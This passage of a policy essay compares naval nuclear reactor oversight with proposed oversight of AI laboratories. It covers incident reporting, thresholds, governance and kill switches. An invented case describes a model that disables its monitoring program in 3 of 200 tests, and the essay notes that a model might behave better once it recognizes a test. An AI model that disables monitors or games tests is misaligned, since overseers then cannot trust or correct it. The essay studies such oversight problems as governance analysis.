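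Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some laboratories carefully filtered what they told the government about their work and plans. One former researcher told them that officials were "not even allowed to talk to people at the labs." These accounts are anonymous and may not describe every company, but resident representatives are meant to solve this problem. Harris and Harris recommended direct channels between officials and technical researchers, especially those working on control of AI, so that information would not have to pass through executives and policy teams.

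The independent evaluators in Anthropic's draft would not fill the role of Naval Reactors' field staff. The laboratory could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on their findings, and they would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The field staff have no such incentive because the government employs them.

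A public AI project could make access a condition of its contracts. Its representatives could have offices at each laboratory, attend meetings about failed tests, interview researchers in private and order a halt to unsafe work. Their job would be easier in one respect than at a reactor, where nobody can rerun an incident exactly as it happened. Laboratories can record nearly everything that happens when they train and test a model, so a representative could read the records or repeat a test afterward.

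Commercial secrecy would be a bigger problem for an AI project than at Bettis and Knolls, which now have the same contractor. AI laboratories are rivals, and an official who had worked in one would know things that another would pay to learn. Companies would also reasonably object if the project asked a competitor to review their work, as naval headquarters could ask Knolls to review Bettis. The project could bar its representatives from moving between companies, but it would then lose some of the benefit of comparing the companies.

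### Reporting faults

Naval sites write incident reports about very small deviations, such as blown fuses, while AI laws require reports only about serious events. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Rule | What sets off a report | Deadline or follow-up |
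|---|---|---|
| Naval incident reports | Almost any departure from normal operation | Stays open until the contractor has finished the agreed correction |
| Energy Department occurrence reports | An event that meets a listed criterion | Two hours to decide whether it qualifies, then two more to notify officials of the more serious kinds |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
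| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An evaluator finds an imminent risk | 72 hours |

Reporting deadlines matter less than whether minor failures are reported at all. If California shortened its deadline from 15 days to one, officials would learn of reportable incidents sooner, but they still would not learn of the minor failures that came before. If an AI laboratory's monitoring software stopped for an hour and nothing went wrong, the laboratory would not have to tell the state. A comparable lapse at a naval site would lead to a meeting, a report and a remedy.

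Anthropic also endorsed the state law SB 53 partly because, without such a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs. But state reporting duties may not last. Anthropic's draft would override some of them, though the company has promised to rewrite that part because its wording was "not precise enough." Hashim wrote that the FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on frontier AI. A public AI project could write reporting rules into its contracts without depending on the state or federal government.

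Reporting rules would be easiest to write for human procedures, because people can recognize procedural mistakes without a theory of how an AI model works. A contractor could report every time an employee tested the wrong version of a model, turned off a monitor or gave an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) more access than allowed.

Odd behavior by the model is harder to report consistently. A naval operator can recognize normal operation because engineers have specified it. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose model, which can respond in different ways to the same request. A busy system might also produce more oddities in an hour than the nine naval prototypes reported in 40 years. The project would need software to sort them, and if that software were an AI model, officials would have to check whether it missed the same things as the model whose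 behavior it was sorting.

A reporting rule also has to overcome the fear of losing money by reporting. A naval contractor with a fixed fee loses little when it reports a fault, but an AI company that also sells its models to the public could lose customers if the report became known, or revenue if the report delayed a release. Confidential reports would help, although the public would then have to rely on the project's word, as it does with Naval Reactors.

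### What a law or a budget cannot supply

Naval Reactors can enforce a radiation limit because dosimeters measure dose and decades of research connect dose to harm. AI has no agreed unit of exposure. Forethought's draft treaty would require the project's approval for training any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, which is more like limiting a reactor's size than an employee's dose. Training computation is a rough guide to a model's abilities and becomes less reliable as developers find more efficient methods, so the treaty would let the project change the threshold.

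The thresholds in Anthropic's draft have the opposite weakness. They are defined by harm itself, such as a death toll of 50, which an engineer cannot measure in a laboratory and keep well below. A useful limit would be measurable in advance and reliably predict harm.

AI also lacks accepted design margins. A reactor designer can calculate the temperature at which fuel will fail and keep the reactor well below it. AI developers can test a model on thousands of tasks, but they cannot calculate how far it is from dangerous behavior. More research could eventually supply such margins, though legislators cannot set a date for that result. Harris and Harris wanted the government to pay for research on control because investors had too little reason to, but they conceded that nobody may be able to control superintelligence.

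The pace of AI development is another obstacle. Naval engineers could watch ship reactors in service for decades and correct their requirements. If an AI review took 180 days, the time allowed for a safety exemption at a weapons site, the laboratory could have a newer model ready before the review ended. Development may also get faster. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes early signs of AI speeding up its own development and predicts that this will increase competition among companies and countries.

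An AI overseer could copy the naval practice of responding to an urgent fault with a cautious, temporary restriction. It could limit who can use a model, or what the model can connect to, while experts investigate.

The hardest condition to reproduce may be that Bettis and Knolls have only one customer, the government. AI companies have a large commercial market for the same product that the government would be buying. Harris and Harris cited expectations that the largest computing companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, an amount equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. The first Genesis awards, at up to $5 billion, were less than 2 percent of that $300 billion.

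Harris and Harris suggested letting investors earn a return by selling some of the project's models. That would help pay for the work, but it would also give contractors a reason to press for deployment. The fee the Energy Department pays Fluor to run the naval laboratories does not change if Naval Reactors rejects a valve. An AI contractor whose investors were waiting for sales could lose far more than its fee each time the project rejected a model.

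Forethought's proposed ban on outside training would bring the project closer to being the companies' only customer, because they could develop new frontier models only with its permission. The ban would need agreement from several governments and a way to detect violations, and companies could still sell the models they already had. For now, a company that disliked the project's requirements could decline the contract if commercial customers and investors would fund it instead.

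### Several governments and one line of authority

Giving one person the final word would be harder in a multinational project. Under Forethought's plan, deploying a model is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the votes, which depend on investment, and agreement from at least two-thirds of the founding members. If all nine countries suggested in the plan joined as founders, any four could block a deployment.

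The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders a combined 15 percent. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought nearly all of the 23 percent set aside for later investors, and their shares were excluded from the vote count, the United States would have just over two-thirds of the remaining votes. The founders' agreement would then be the only real check on the United States.

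Leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centers that could shut down the computers, mainly to protect against a US takeover. If each government could use the switches alone, nine governments would have the power to stop work, which Naval Reactors gives to technical staff who answer to one director.

Forethought tries to limit the confusion by giving other countries a say in only a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. Similarly, member states governed Intelsat, but a private American company, COMSAT, managed it for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat is a less demanding test of this arrangement, however, because its members did not have to decide whether each new satellite might escape its operators' control.

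The members could instead choose a technical director together, for a fixed term. They would vote on the safety requirements and leave exceptions to the director, whom only a large majority could remove. Naval Reactors offers a precedent, since two secretaries must agree to remove its director early. The precedent is limited because both secretaries work for a president who can settle a dispute between them, while nine governments have no common superior.

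Security rules would also be a problem for a multinational project. The June 2026 order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using its new models. The project could not work under such a rule, because British or Japanese engineers would need to inspect the models they were responsible for.

### A model that fails one test

An invented case shows how the two styles of oversight might work. A laboratory under contract has built a model that finds and repairs flaws in government software. The model passes every safety test except one, which requires that it never turn off a program monitoring it. It did so in 3 of 200 attempts. The laboratory asks to deploy the model anyway, with a second monitor as a backup.

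Under a naval-style overseer, the laboratory's engineers write a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. The colleague who ran the test thinks the second monitor has the same weakness as the first, and the engineers must record and answer that objection. At headquarters, the engineer responsible for monitoring consults specialists in security and testing, then asks the laboratory what caused the three failures.

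The laboratory retrains the model, runs the test another 200 times and gets no failures. The model could still be failing 1.5 percent of the time, since a model with that failure rate would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 200 attempts. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, the laboratory would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At a million tasks a day, even that rate could mean up to 1,000 failures daily. These calculations assume that the test resembles real use and that the model does not behave better because it recognizes a test.

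The engineer might therefore refuse general deployment but let the model work on an isolated copy of the software, where disabling a monitor would do little harm. The other sections agree, and a representative at the laboratory watches the longer test. If the laboratory still objects, its manager can take the case to the director. The incident report stays open until the laboratory has found the cause and headquarters has accepted the remedy.

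With oversight like that of the weapons sites, the request might never reach a senior official. Because the test is the laboratory's own requirement, not a federal regulation, its managers could record the failure in their self-assessment system, rate it as minor and approve the backup monitor themselves. The field office might notice later, if it had someone who understood the test.

If the test were a federal requirement, the laboratory could sound out officials before applying for an exemption. The field office would have 14 days to forward the application, and the program office would have 180 days to decide. The program office wants the software repaired and would have to pay for more work if it refused. If military and civilian offices both planned to use the model, both would have to approve. A central technical authority could block the exemption even if the head of the program wanted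 it. The naval system has no such safeguard when its director is in a hurry.

If the laboratory were instead selling the model as its own product under Anthropic's draft bill, the government probably could not act on three failures in 200 attempts, because they would not show that a catastrophe was imminent.

The naval system does better in this example mainly because the engineer knew how much 200 clean attempts could prove. An overseer without that knowledge might approve the model under either system, perhaps faster under the naval one.

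### Which features a project could have, and when

A public AI project could adopt the formal parts of the naval system almost at once. The table groups the system's main features by the obstacle to adopting them.

| Naval feature | When an AI project could have it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| One technical director with a long term | By law or budget | A statute like the one that protects the 1982 executive order. A multinational project would also need its members to agree. |
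| The right to refuse a contractor's work | By law or budget | Contracts that give the project ownership of its models, or control over their release |
| Representatives inside the laboratories | By law or budget | Access written into contracts, with protection for trade secrets |
| Reports of small procedural faults | By law or budget | A contract rule and enough staff to read the reports |
| A fixed fee | By law or budget | A contract term, though commercial sales could outweigh it |
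| Government engineers who can judge the work | Only with time | Competitive pay, training and years of experience |
| Memory of why each requirement exists | Only with time | Low turnover and good records |
| Employees who report their own mistakes | Only with time | Repeated evidence that reporting is safe and leads to corrections |
| Exposure limits | Not now | A measurable quantity that reliably predicts harm |
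| Calculated design margins | Not now | A way to calculate how close a model is to dangerous behavior |
| Slow product cycles | Not now | Less competition, or an enforceable agreement to slow down |
| One customer and no larger market | Not now | A ban on frontier development outside the project, or far more public money |
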